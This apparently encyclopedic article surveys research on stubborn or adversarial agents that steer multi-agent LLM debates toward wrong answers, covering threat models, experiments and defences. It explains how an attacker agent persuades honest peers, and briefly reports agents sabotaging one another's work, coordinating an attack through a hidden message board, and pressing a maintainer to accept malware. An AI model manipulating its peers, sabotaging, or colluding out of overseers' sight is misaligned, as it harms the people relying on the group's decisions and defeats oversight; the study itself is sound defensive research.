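# Stubborn AI agents as a security risk in multi-agent systems

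## What a stubborn AI agent is and why it can threaten a group

In research on groups of AI systems, a stubborn agent is one that keeps its position whatever the others say. An agent here is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that can also plan, use tools and remember earlier steps. Developers increasingly have several agents discuss a question and decide on an answer together. A stubborn agent can draw the others towards its answer or stop the group from agreeing, which is a security problem if somebody stands to gain from a wrong decision. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from laboratory simulations.

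### How a group of agents decides

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on security, defines a multi-agent system as at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated tasks. Three copies of the same model therefore qualify if each participates separately. *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (idw, 2026), a press statement on research at the German security centre CISPA, gives the example of software development, where one agent might plan a program, another write the code and a third review it.

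Groups of agents usually reach decisions over several rounds. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure with three agents from different vendors. In Round 0, each agent reads the question alone and gives an answer with its reasons. In Round 1, each reads what the other two wrote, answers again, and states whether it changed its position and why. Round 2 repeats this, and the agents then decide by majority vote on their final answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes much the same sequence and presents it as standard in the field.

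It also matters which agents can read each other's messages. In a fully connected network, every agent reads every other agent's messages. In a star-shaped network, the outer agents, or leaves, exchange messages only with a central agent, the hub. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the study behind the CISPA statement, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) place an attacker at the hub of a star, at a leaf, and in a fully connected network.

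There are three common ways to end a discussion. In a simple majority vote, each agent backs one answer and the answer with the most votes wins. Under a consensus rule, the agents keep talking until enough of them agree on an answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) test thresholds of more than half, more than 66% and all of the agents in *Voting or Consensus?*. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, also compares a third method, in which one designated agent, the judge, chooses the answer.

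Researchers disagree about which decision rule copes best with a single wrong member. Kaesberg and colleagues favour consensus because several agents must accept a statement before it stands, and they found that plausible answers containing errors easily fooled voters. *L-MAD* (2026) reports the opposite for small models, of about 8 billion parameters, in legal reasoning. When pressed to agree, these models uncritically adopt the dominant view, while a final vote keeps their analyses separate. The tasks may explain part of the conflict, since Kaesberg and colleagues found that consensus did better on knowledge questions, by 2.8%, and voting did better on reasoning, by 13.2%. Their agents were also cooperative and made ordinary mistakes. An agent that refuses to change its answer is harder to handle, because a unanimity rule lets it block any decision.

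### Where stubbornness comes from

An agent's owner may want it to be stubborn. CISPA researcher Samira Abedini gives the example of an open network in which agents from different providers work together, and one provider configures its agent to steer the joint decision in the provider's favor. No single operator can instruct every agent in an open network, so members with different goals have to reach agreement by deliberation. An agent configured to steer the decision this way is a stubborn attacker, and the members that pursue the group's stated task are the honest agents.

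Stubbornness can also come from a role prompt, which is text that tells a model what character to play. He et al. gave their three agents different roles for variety. One role they describe is a conservative auditor who resists conformity, and they did not intend it to cause harm. Abedini et al. let their attacker use the same technique to make an agent authoritative, persuasive and insistent on incorrect reasoning. An observer therefore cannot tell from a firm persona alone whose interests the agent serves.

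Finally, an agent can be stubborn by disposition, without anyone having asked for it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how often 23 openly available models gave up a correct answer after reading that four other agents all preferred the same wrong one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the rate ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. The model with the lowest rate, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, had not been instructed to hold out. But a model's stubbornness can depend on the kind of question. The same model abandoned 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no options to choose from.

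*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more aggressive form of unintended persistence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that their peers were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, locking accounts and killing processes. This goes well beyond holding firm in a discussion, but it happened for the same reason, which is that each agent kept pursuing its own directive when the situation called for a pause. Most runs with two older models ended in force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

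### Why the danger needs agents that yield

Suppose three agents must estimate a quantity whose true value is 0. Two honest agents start at 0, and a stubborn agent starts at 1 and never changes its answer. In each round, the honest agents replace their answers with the average of all three. Their answer is 1/3 after one round and 5/9 after two. Each round closes a third of the remaining distance to 1, so after t rounds their answer is 1 − (2/3)^t, which approaches the stubborn agent's answer.

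| Round | Honest agents' answer if only the third agent never moves | If all three average | If nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the third agent also averages, all three meet at 1/3 and stay there. If the honest agents refuse to move, they outvote the third by two to one. The group moves all the way to 1 only when the third agent refuses to move and the honest agents keep averaging. If the agents had to round their answers to 0 or 1 for a vote, the honest pair would already vote for 1 after the second round. Adding honest agents slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With nine of them, each averaging all ten answers, they still reach 0.65 after ten rounds.

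Language models do not literally average numbers, and they may partly hold on to their initial beliefs, so Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a formula from sociology that gives starting beliefs a weight of their own. The calculation assumes that honest agents shift their beliefs toward those of others. Hussain and Nielbo directly measured this conformity, the tendency to adopt what others say because they say it. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading scripted claims from its supposed peers. A single wrong peer reversed 11.2% of correct answers on MMLU, 36.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 42.5% on SimpleQA. When four peers agreed on the wrong answer, the figures rose to 22.8%, 54.8% and 71.0%. Between 84% and 89% of the abandoned answers changed to the exact answer the peers had given, so the models were following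 the group and not merely becoming confused.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to dislodge. To allow for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that had already survived one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Larger models were no more resistant within the range tested, 14 to 70 billion parameters, but models with higher accuracy yielded less on the two multiple-choice tests.

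Peers who asserted the wrong answer with great certainty persuaded less than peers who simply stated it, and adding a one-line reason helped slightly on MMLU. The number of peers giving the wrong answer mattered more. This suggests that a lone stubborn agent could become dangerous in stages, since each member it wins over adds to the pressure on the rest. The experiment did not test this, because its peers were scripted and each model replied only once. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* studied live discussion among seven models from seven providers, which judged 600 pieces of code separately and then over three rounds of debate. A single round was enough to erase the disagreement that later checks would have needed.

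### How it differs from prompt injection and from a takeover

A stubborn attacker "simply uses the regular communication channels between the agents", according to Abedini, quoted by idw. It does not use prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its owner. Nor does it use a takeover, in which the attacker gains full control of someone else's agent.

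The threat model of Abedini and colleagues specifies what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can give its own agent any instructions and may know how the discussion works. It cannot rewrite an honest agent's instructions, add or remove connections, or send messages out of turn. It also cannot see the other agents' instructions or private starting beliefs, and it does not know the shape of the network. All agents in the setting reason equally well. Within these limits, the attacker's agent can influence the group only by taking a position and continuing to defend it.

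This makes detection harder, because a filter that searches for smuggled commands will find none in a message that states a wrong answer and offers a weak argument for it. The argument need not contain a falsehood. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) lists framing and selective disclosure among the ways a malicious member can influence others, and Yang and colleagues cite work in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false belief.

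### Security surveys and real incidents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) observes that most classifications of AI agent security still start from the single agent and its parts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* does list multi-agent security separately, as one of seven risk factors. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) include the spread of malicious information and collective bias among the threats that arise from interaction, and describe research on such dynamic risks as largely exploratory.

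Yang and colleagues classify the stubborn attacker most precisely. In their scheme, it is a "member adversary", one that controls a participant in the system, and the damage it does is a failure of "collective-decision integrity". They count a drop in accuracy as a security failure only if it violates a property the system was supposed to protect, and they require evidence that the interaction made the difference before calling a threat specific to groups. The three-agent example meets the second requirement, because the agents vote two to one for the right answer without messages but choose the wrong one after exchanging them.

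As far as public reporting shows, nobody has traced a real incident to a stubborn agent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson reviewed three prominent cases and attributed none of them to an agent that refused to change its mind. In the first, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through a hidden message board. In the second, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed an open-source project's maintainer to accept malware during a security test. In the third, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

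The Hugging Face case offers some evidence that agents yield to their peers. Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have been more a justification than a cause. The evidence for the full threat, in which one agent holds firm and the rest give way, comes from experiments.

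### Wrong decisions, deadlock and dissenters who are right

A stubborn agent can lead a group to a wrong decision or keep it from deciding at all, depending partly on the group's decision rule. If the honest agents adopt the stubborn agent's position, the group decides wrongly under any of the usual rules. If they keep their own position, a majority vote still gives the right answer, but a group that requires unanimity never finishes. Deadlock doesn't prove that a member is stubborn, though, because overly agreeable agents can also cause it. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended with no decision because the agents often voted for everything.

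A group cannot safely ignore an agent just because it refuses to change its answer, since that agent may be right. In the debates of He and colleagues, 686 of 1,754 questions ended in a two-to-one split, and the lone agent was correct in 175 of those (25.5%). These cases are hard to recognise. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* reports that when a language model read the full debate and decided whether to overturn the majority, only 42.7% of its reversals were correct. He and colleagues also trained a small statistical classifier on features of the debate, including whether the minority had kept its position throughout and whether it had brought new arguments, and 81.2% of the classifier's reversals were correct.

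Anthropic tested groups of four agents in which the facts known to everyone favoured the wrong option and individual members held the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. Such a group needs members who argue for an unpopular point and others who are willing to be persuaded by it. Making every agent firmer reduces that willingness. Reflection, the strongest of the published remedies for conformity that Hussain and Nielbo tried, raised the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept under pressure by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of errors that they corrected when their peers were right by 15.3 points.

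## A debate in which one agent always defends a wrong answer

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first experiments on a stubborn attacker. Three copies of the same language model debated multiple-choice questions, with one copy assigned a wrong answer to defend. For most of the models tested, the other two copies became much less accurate as the debate went on.

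### The 2024 experiment

Each debate followed the usual procedure. The agents answered separately in the first round, revised their answers in two more rounds, and then took a majority vote. The attacker, which the researchers call the adversary, also voted. Its task was to convince the others, and the researchers reminded it after each round to keep its answer.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. They drew 100 questions from each of four sets and ran the test five times. The sets were MMLU; TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of a common misconception; MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams; and Scalr, which covers legal questions from Supreme Court cases.

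The researchers measured how group accuracy and agreement with the adversary changed between the first and last rounds. Group accuracy is the share of questions on which the majority vote is right. Agreement is the average share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the adversary has probably won agents over. Either change alone could have another explanation. Accuracy could fall because the honest agents become confused and give scattered answers, and agreement could rise because the adversary gives in.

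The table gives both changes in percentage points, with group accuracy before the slash and agreement with the adversary after it.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
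| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |

GPT-3.5 lost the most, about 24 points on average, and GPT-4o ended with almost the same score it started with. Averaged over the five models, the loss was largest on MMLU (18.6 points) and smallest on Scalr (9.6).

The honest agents' accuracy is a cleaner measure of persuasion because it leaves out the adversary's vote. It fell by 8 to 28 points in every test of the four weaker models. In the most extreme case, Llama on MedMCQA, the honest agents went from 43.1% correct to 21.3% after one exchange and 15.9% after two. Both later scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

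GPT-4o's good result is harder to interpret because GPT-4o also played the adversary, and did so badly. On MMLU, the adversary gave the correct answer 33% of the time in the first round, despite its instructions, and 16% of the time in the last. Its agreement with the honest agents was bound to fall as it moved towards the wrong answer it was supposed to defend. The honest agents' accuracy barely changed, from 85% to 83.5%. Because the test pairs each model with a copy of itself, it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good at resisting persuasion or bad at persuading.

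### The arithmetic of the vote

An adversary can lower a group's score without persuading anyone, because it takes the place of an honest agent. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate this effect for agents that are each right with probability p, independently of one another. Three honest agents produce a correct majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If one of the three always votes for a wrong answer, both others must be right, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.8, group accuracy falls from 89.6% to 64%.

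The study's headline finding, that an adversary lowers group accuracy by 10% to almost 40%, includes the lost vote because it compares debates with and without an adversary. The table above compares two rounds of the same attacked debate. The adversary votes in both, so the change between them does not include the lost vote. The formula probably overstates the loss, though, because copies of one model tend to be right about the same questions. The honest GPT-3.5 agents began TruthfulQA with 55.5% accuracy, which would imply a group accuracy of 31%, but the actual figure was 47%.

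Adding a fourth agent to the debate changes the calculation. Suppose three honest agents start with the right answer and face one attacker, and each honest agent independently has a 20% chance of adopting the attacker's answer.

| Honest agents won over | Votes, right to wrong | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3–1 | Right | 51.2% |
| 1 | 2–2 | Tie | 38.4% |
| 2 | 1–3 | Wrong | 9.6% |
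| 3 | 0–4 | Wrong | 0.8% |

With three honest agents, one convert produces a tie, and two give the attacker a 3–1 win. The tie rule therefore decides a large share of the cases. If the group settles ties with a coin flip, it is wrong 29.6% of the time. With two honest agents, a single convert gives the attacker a 2–1 win, and the group is wrong 36% of the time. With four, the honest agents still win 3–2 after losing one convert, and the group is wrong 18.1% of the time.

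These figures probably overstate how well larger groups resist, because each agent that adopts the wrong answer adds to the pressure on those that haven't. On the other hand, an agent that abandons the right answer for a third option doesn't help the attacker much. If one agent does this in a group of four, the vote is 2–1–1 and the right answer still wins.

### More agents, more rounds and a warning

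Amayuelas and colleagues tested larger groups on TruthfulQA, with up to six agents including the adversary. Larger groups were more accurate, as expected with only one adversary, but their accuracy fell by a similar proportion from round to round. Extending the debates to as many as nine rounds did not help the honest agents recover. Agents that had switched to the wrong answer tended to keep it.

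Amayuelas and colleagues tested one defence, which was to warn the honest agents that some participants might be trying to mislead them. The warning generally raised accuracy and lowered agreement with the adversary, but it did not work for every model, and the researchers judged it insufficient.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). They placed one adversarial agent in a debate between language models and had it make coherent, confident and misleading arguments. Accuracy fell by 10–40%, and consensus on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. More agents, more rounds and simple warnings again gave no reliable protection. Because the range of damage and several of the methods are so close to those of the 2024 experiment, the study adds little independent evidence of how large the damage is.

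Kraidia and colleagues report that two techniques for improving a model's answers can also strengthen an attack by making flawed arguments seem more credible. One is to have the model draft several arguments and keep the best. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies the model with documents on the question and had this effect even when the documents were poor.

Amayuelas and colleagues had tried versions of both on TruthfulQA, with less consistent results. Choosing the best of several arguments increased GPT-3.5's accuracy loss from 25.6 to 32.4 points, but agreement with the adversary rose by 30 points instead of 40. Background documents made the GPT-3.5 adversary slightly less effective.

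Whether confidence helps is also doubtful, given that a show of certainty made peers less persuasive in Hussain and Nielbo's tests.

### A judge that hears both sides once

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, removed the repeated rounds. One agent explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question, another argued for a false one, and a third, the judge, chose between them. All three agents in a debate were the same model. The researchers randomised the order of the two answers and varied their maximum length from 30 to 300 words. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

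The simplest measure of the outcome is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also measured how confident the judge was. They asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, divided the rating by 5, and multiplied the result by a second figure between 0.5 and 1, which they calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible verdicts. For example, a rating of 4 and a second figure of 0.92 give a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

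The confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, or CW-POR, is the total confidence behind the wrong verdicts divided by the total confidence behind all verdicts. Suppose a judge gets one of four questions wrong, an unweighted rate of 25%. If its confidence is 0.736 in the wrong verdict and 0.4 in each of the three correct ones, the CW-POR is 0.736 / 1.936, or 38%. If its confidence is instead 0.4 in the wrong verdict and 0.736 in each correct one, the CW-POR is 0.4 / 2.608, or 15%. If a judge is equally confident in every verdict, its CW-POR equals the unweighted rate.

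Most models had their lowest CW-POR when answers were limited to 90–120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers lacked the detail a judge needs, and that longer ones left more room for rhetoric. Phi-4 14B, one of the two largest models, remained fairly confident even when it was wrong.

The experiment shows that a false speaker can win without any chance to be stubborn, since each speaker has only one turn. It doesn't show that rhetoric was the reason, because the false speaker was always told to be forceful and emotional and the true speaker to be neutral. The experiment also didn't test two neutral speakers, and a small judge may have chosen some false answers because they matched misconceptions it had already learned.

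### Refusal to move or quality of argument

The adversary in the 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues never changed its answer and argued as persuasively as it could. Separating the effects of these two behaviors would require a stubborn agent that gives no reasons and a persuasive agent that is free to concede, and the study had neither. The attacker that Abedini and colleagues later placed in star-shaped and fully connected networks also combined stubbornness with persuasion.

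The results by round partly show how much of the harm came from the adversary's stubbornness. In the first exchange, a stubborn agent looks the same as an honest agent that has made a mistake, so its refusal to change its answer can matter only afterwards. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 55.5% to 41.4% after the first exchange and to 28.3% after the second. About half of the loss therefore came before the adversary had refused to change its answer. The share was about a third for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and four-fifths for Llama on MedMCQA. The later losses might have been smaller if the adversary had conceded, but by then some honest agents were also defending the wrong answer.

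Better evidence on the effect of argument comes from experiments that test a peer's answer and reasoning separately. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed small open models either a peer's answer without its reasoning or the reasoning without the final line that stated the answer, and measured how far each moved the model towards the peer's position. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect in Qwen3.5-9B and 60% in Gemma-4-E4B. The two effects aren't fully separated, because reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports.

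In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the wrong answer the same and varied only what accompanied it. The table shows how often three models adopted that answer when a single peer gave it.

| What the peer's message contained | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
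| General text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A specific argument worked best on all three models. But GPT-4o also yielded more often to text that merely resembled reasoning, while DeepSeek yielded to it less often. Hao and colleagues had selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give way, so we can infer little about ordinary debates from the rates. The messages with arguments were also longer, which may explain some of the difference.

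A stubborn attacker does more damage when it argues better. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an attacker that never changed its wrong answer cut a group's accuracy from 69% to 25% when its arguments were improved. The strongest earlier attack cut accuracy to 43%.

Stubbornness does not guarantee influence either. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (2026) describes debates between three models about photographs of plants, with no attacker among them. Grok-4.20 was the most stubborn, revising its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, and it was among the least accurate. Its peers cited its reasoning 446 times when they changed their verdicts, compared with 899 times for GPT-4.1, which was less stubborn. These are raw counts, and a model that disagrees with its peers more often has more chances to change their verdicts, but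 they suggest that stubbornness is only part of what makes an agent influential.

### How many agents would have switched anyway

Agents change their answers even in debates without an attacker, so an attacker doesn't cause every switch in an attacked debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) recorded the positions of newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, as they discussed 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three. In groups of two, agents switched options in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. Across both group sizes, agents ended with the option they started with 92.2–96.6% of the time.

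Qian then privately told one member to oppose what the other had just written. The other member switched in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debates continued without this instruction. On these figures, most of the switches would have happened anyway.

This doesn't apply directly to the 2024 results, because Qian's questions have no correct answer, so no member could be shown to be wrong, and the forced opposition lasted for only one reply. Qian's models were also two years newer.

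On questions with correct answers, the background rate can be much higher. Hao and colleagues took MMLU-Pro questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without seeing any other answer. The agents changed 37% of their answers. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depended on the wording of the request. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Amayuelas and colleagues also asked their agents to re-examine their answers in every round, so some of the switching in their debates would probably have happened even if the agents hadn't seen each other's answers.

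That does not explain why accuracy fell so sharply. When Hao and colleagues' agents reconsidered alone, their accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. Reconsidering can make some models worse, as Batra and colleagues saw with Llama-3.1-8B. Honest peers can also do harm. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that models in ordinary debates frequently switch from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' reasoning. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate without an attacker than after separate reflection.

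*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Three copies of a model debated for five rounds, with and without an adversary in one seat. The paper reports how often at least one honest agent was wrong by the end on questions that every honest agent had answered correctly at the start. For Llama-3.1-70B on hard mathematics problems, the share was 13.6% without an adversary and 30.8% with one. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 8.7% to 9.1% on the same problems and from 0.4% to 7.3% on the science questions of SciBench.

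The small change for GPT-4.1 on mathematics is the net result of two larger, opposing effects. In some debates, the adversary got the other agents to settle on a plausible wrong answer and kept them from recovering. In others, its presence made them less likely to talk themselves out of a correct answer.

Nilayam and colleagues also replaced one honest Llama agent with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and left the adversary in place. Among questions answered correctly at first, the share lost during the debate fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. They attribute the drop to the group's diversity, but gpt-oss-120b may simply have been better at the problems. When it joined two Llama agents in a debate without an adversary, the agents finished with 71% accuracy, compared with 42% for three copies of Llama.

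## Agents that hold their ground without being told to

The adversary in the debates of Amayuelas and colleagues kept its wrong answer because the researchers told it to, but agents can also hold firm without being instructed to. Four experiments with no attacker test whether this depends on the persona an agent plays, its confidence, the answer a group starts with, or whether the model reasons before it replies. Two of them count how often an individual agent gives way, one records how confident the agents are, and one tracks the group as a whole.

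### Which personas give way

A role prompt can give an agent a persona, such as a profession or a demographic identity. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) tested whether a persona affects which agent gives way. They tried five gender personas and four racial ones on GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the basic test, two copies of a model exchanged views once, and only one copy had a persona. The researchers fixed both opening statements in advance so that only the persona varied.

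They scored each persona on two traits. Insistence is the share of cases in which the agent with the persona does not adopt its partner's position. Trustworthiness is the share in which the partner adopts the agent's position. An agent that yields in 40 of 100 cases and wins its partner over in 70 has an insistence of 60% and a trustworthiness of 70%. Because insistence measures only resistance, an agent can score high on it without arguing forcefully.

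In the first task, two agents worked together on 455 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, one starting from the right answer and the other from a wrong one. In the second, one agent tried to change another's view on 854 political, ethical and social claims. Averaged over models and tasks, the highest- and lowest-scoring personas were 6.7 percentage points apart in trustworthiness and 4.7 points apart in insistence.

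The extended version, *From Single to Societal* (2025), lists each persona's scores. This table shows how often a persuader changed its partner's view in the second task.

| Persuader's persona | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| Man | 71.6% | 40.8% | 76.7% |
| Woman | 77.0% | 44.6% | 80.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
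| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |

Agents with the White persona persuaded least often on all three models, slightly less often than agents with no persona. Agents with the Black persona persuaded 7 to 10 percentage points more often than agents with no persona, and those with the woman persona persuaded 4 to 5 points more often than those with the man persona. The overall rates are high partly because the researchers had the listening agents state a position without giving reasons, which made them easier to persuade.

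The gaps persisted when both agents had personas and talked for five rounds. Black personas persuaded White ones nearly 10 points more often than the reverse on GPT-4o and Gemini, and 24 points more often on DeepSeek. On Gemini, the gap widened to 27 points as the researchers added persuaders. On the science questions, groups settled on the woman's answer about 8 points more often than on the man's. In most settings, agents also yielded more often to partners with the same persona. When Gemini agents with racial personas discussed the claims, they yielded to such partners in 46.0% of cases, compared with 33.7% across all pairs.

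The pattern is less regular than these figures suggest, and nobody could use it to pick a reliably stubborn persona. Gemini pairs that agreed on a science question were right 67.3% of the time when the Black persona had started with the correct answer, and 50.5% when the White persona had. In groups of four, the figures were 58.5% and 68.4%, and the White personas also had the advantage in groups of six. Insistence also depends on the task. On Gemini, the White persona was the least insistent of the four racial personas on science questions and the most insistent on the contested claims.

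Li and colleagues argue that differences in ability don't explain the gaps, because accuracy varied little between personas when they worked alone. That is true of Gemini, whose gender personas differed by 2.2 points in accuracy and 10.8 in trustworthiness on the science questions, but not of DeepSeek, where the accuracy gap (4.4 points) was larger than the trustworthiness gap (2.6). Differences in accuracy can't explain the results on contested claims, because those claims have no correct answer.

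Personality traits may have a larger effect than demographic labels. In a survival exercise described in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly extraverted agents reached agreement in 80% of cases, compared with 40% for those low in extraversion. The figures for high and low agreeableness were 90% and 70%. *When Order Matters* (2026) uses the same two traits to control how agents influence each other in a debate.

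### Two debaters who both expect to win

An agent might also hold firm because it overrates its own case. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round, and after writing each speech, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Both sides wrote their openings at the same time, so they made their first estimates before reading any counter-argument.

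The researchers then repeated the debates with copies of the same model on both sides. The table gives the average estimate in each round and the share of debates that ended with both sides above 75%.

| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
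| Copies told that their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100%, and well-judged estimates must average 50% over many debates, whatever each debater has read. By the closing round, the average debater put its own chance of winning at 83.3%. Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to be above 75%. That is slightly too strong for a single debate, because each model gave its estimate after writing its latest speech and before seeing its opponent's. Two debaters who had each just written an excellent speech could both reasonably be optimistic.

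The rise in confidence matters as much as the level, because reading the other side's case should lower a debater's confidence about as often as it raises it. The models' average confidence rose in every version, even when the researchers had told them that their opponent was equally capable. Human college debaters in an older study also overrated their chances of winning, at 65% on average. But their estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for the models, so at least some of them seem to have noticed when they were likely to lose.

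Asking the models to think through why their opponent might win limited the rise in their confidence to 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Confidence still rose by 6.7 points when the models were falsely told that they faced a highly skilled debater.

These debaters had to defend the side they were given, so the experiment shows that they were overconfident but not that overconfidence makes an agent refuse to change its position. *CRAwDAD* (2025) tests this more directly, because its two models debated questions about cause and effect and could change their answers. Models that defended an answer against criticism reported no loss of confidence. However, in 577 cases the debate corrected a first speaker that had been wrong and more than 90% confident. Stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will yield. It also isn't always faithful to the model's private estimate. In Prasad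 and Nguyen's experiment, the two disagreed in 9% to 20% of the cases where the model's private notes contained a numerical estimate, depending on the version of the debate.

In *CRAwDAD*, models were more likely to yield to a confident opponent, unlike the models that Hussain and Nielbo tested with scripted peers. The two results may not conflict, because the confident debaters in *CRAwDAD* may have had better arguments.

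### When the group's first answer wins

A group of agents can be stubborn even if its members are not. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studies this with Fibonacci Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from a pile. Each may take at most twice as many as the other has just taken. The best move can be calculated, so the researchers could tell whether a debate had led a team of agents towards the right move or away from it.

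Oh and colleagues first asked a model for its move 20 times and used how often it chose each move as that move's probability, so a move chosen 12 times had a probability of 0.6. The agents then held three rounds of ordinary debate. Every move that started above 0.5 ended with a higher probability, whether or not it was a good move. They call this belief entrenchment.

They explain it with a formula for two agents. Let p(0) be a move's probability before the debate and p(t) its probability after round t. Then

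p(t+1) = p(t)² + 2p(t)(1 − p(t)) × p(0)

The first term is the chance that both agents already favour the move. The second covers the cases in which only one of them does, and assumes that the move then wins with a probability equal to its original popularity. Subtracting p(t) from both sides gives the change in a single round:

p(t+1) − p(t) = p(t)(1 − p(t)) × (2p(0) − 1)

The last factor is positive if the move started above 0.5 and negative if it started below, which is where the threshold comes from.

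| Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The formula does not include correctness. If the best move starts at 0.4, three rounds of debate reduce it to 0.26. Oh and colleagues therefore blame both the bias that the model brings to the debate and a discussion among near-identical agents that rewards arguments for being popular.

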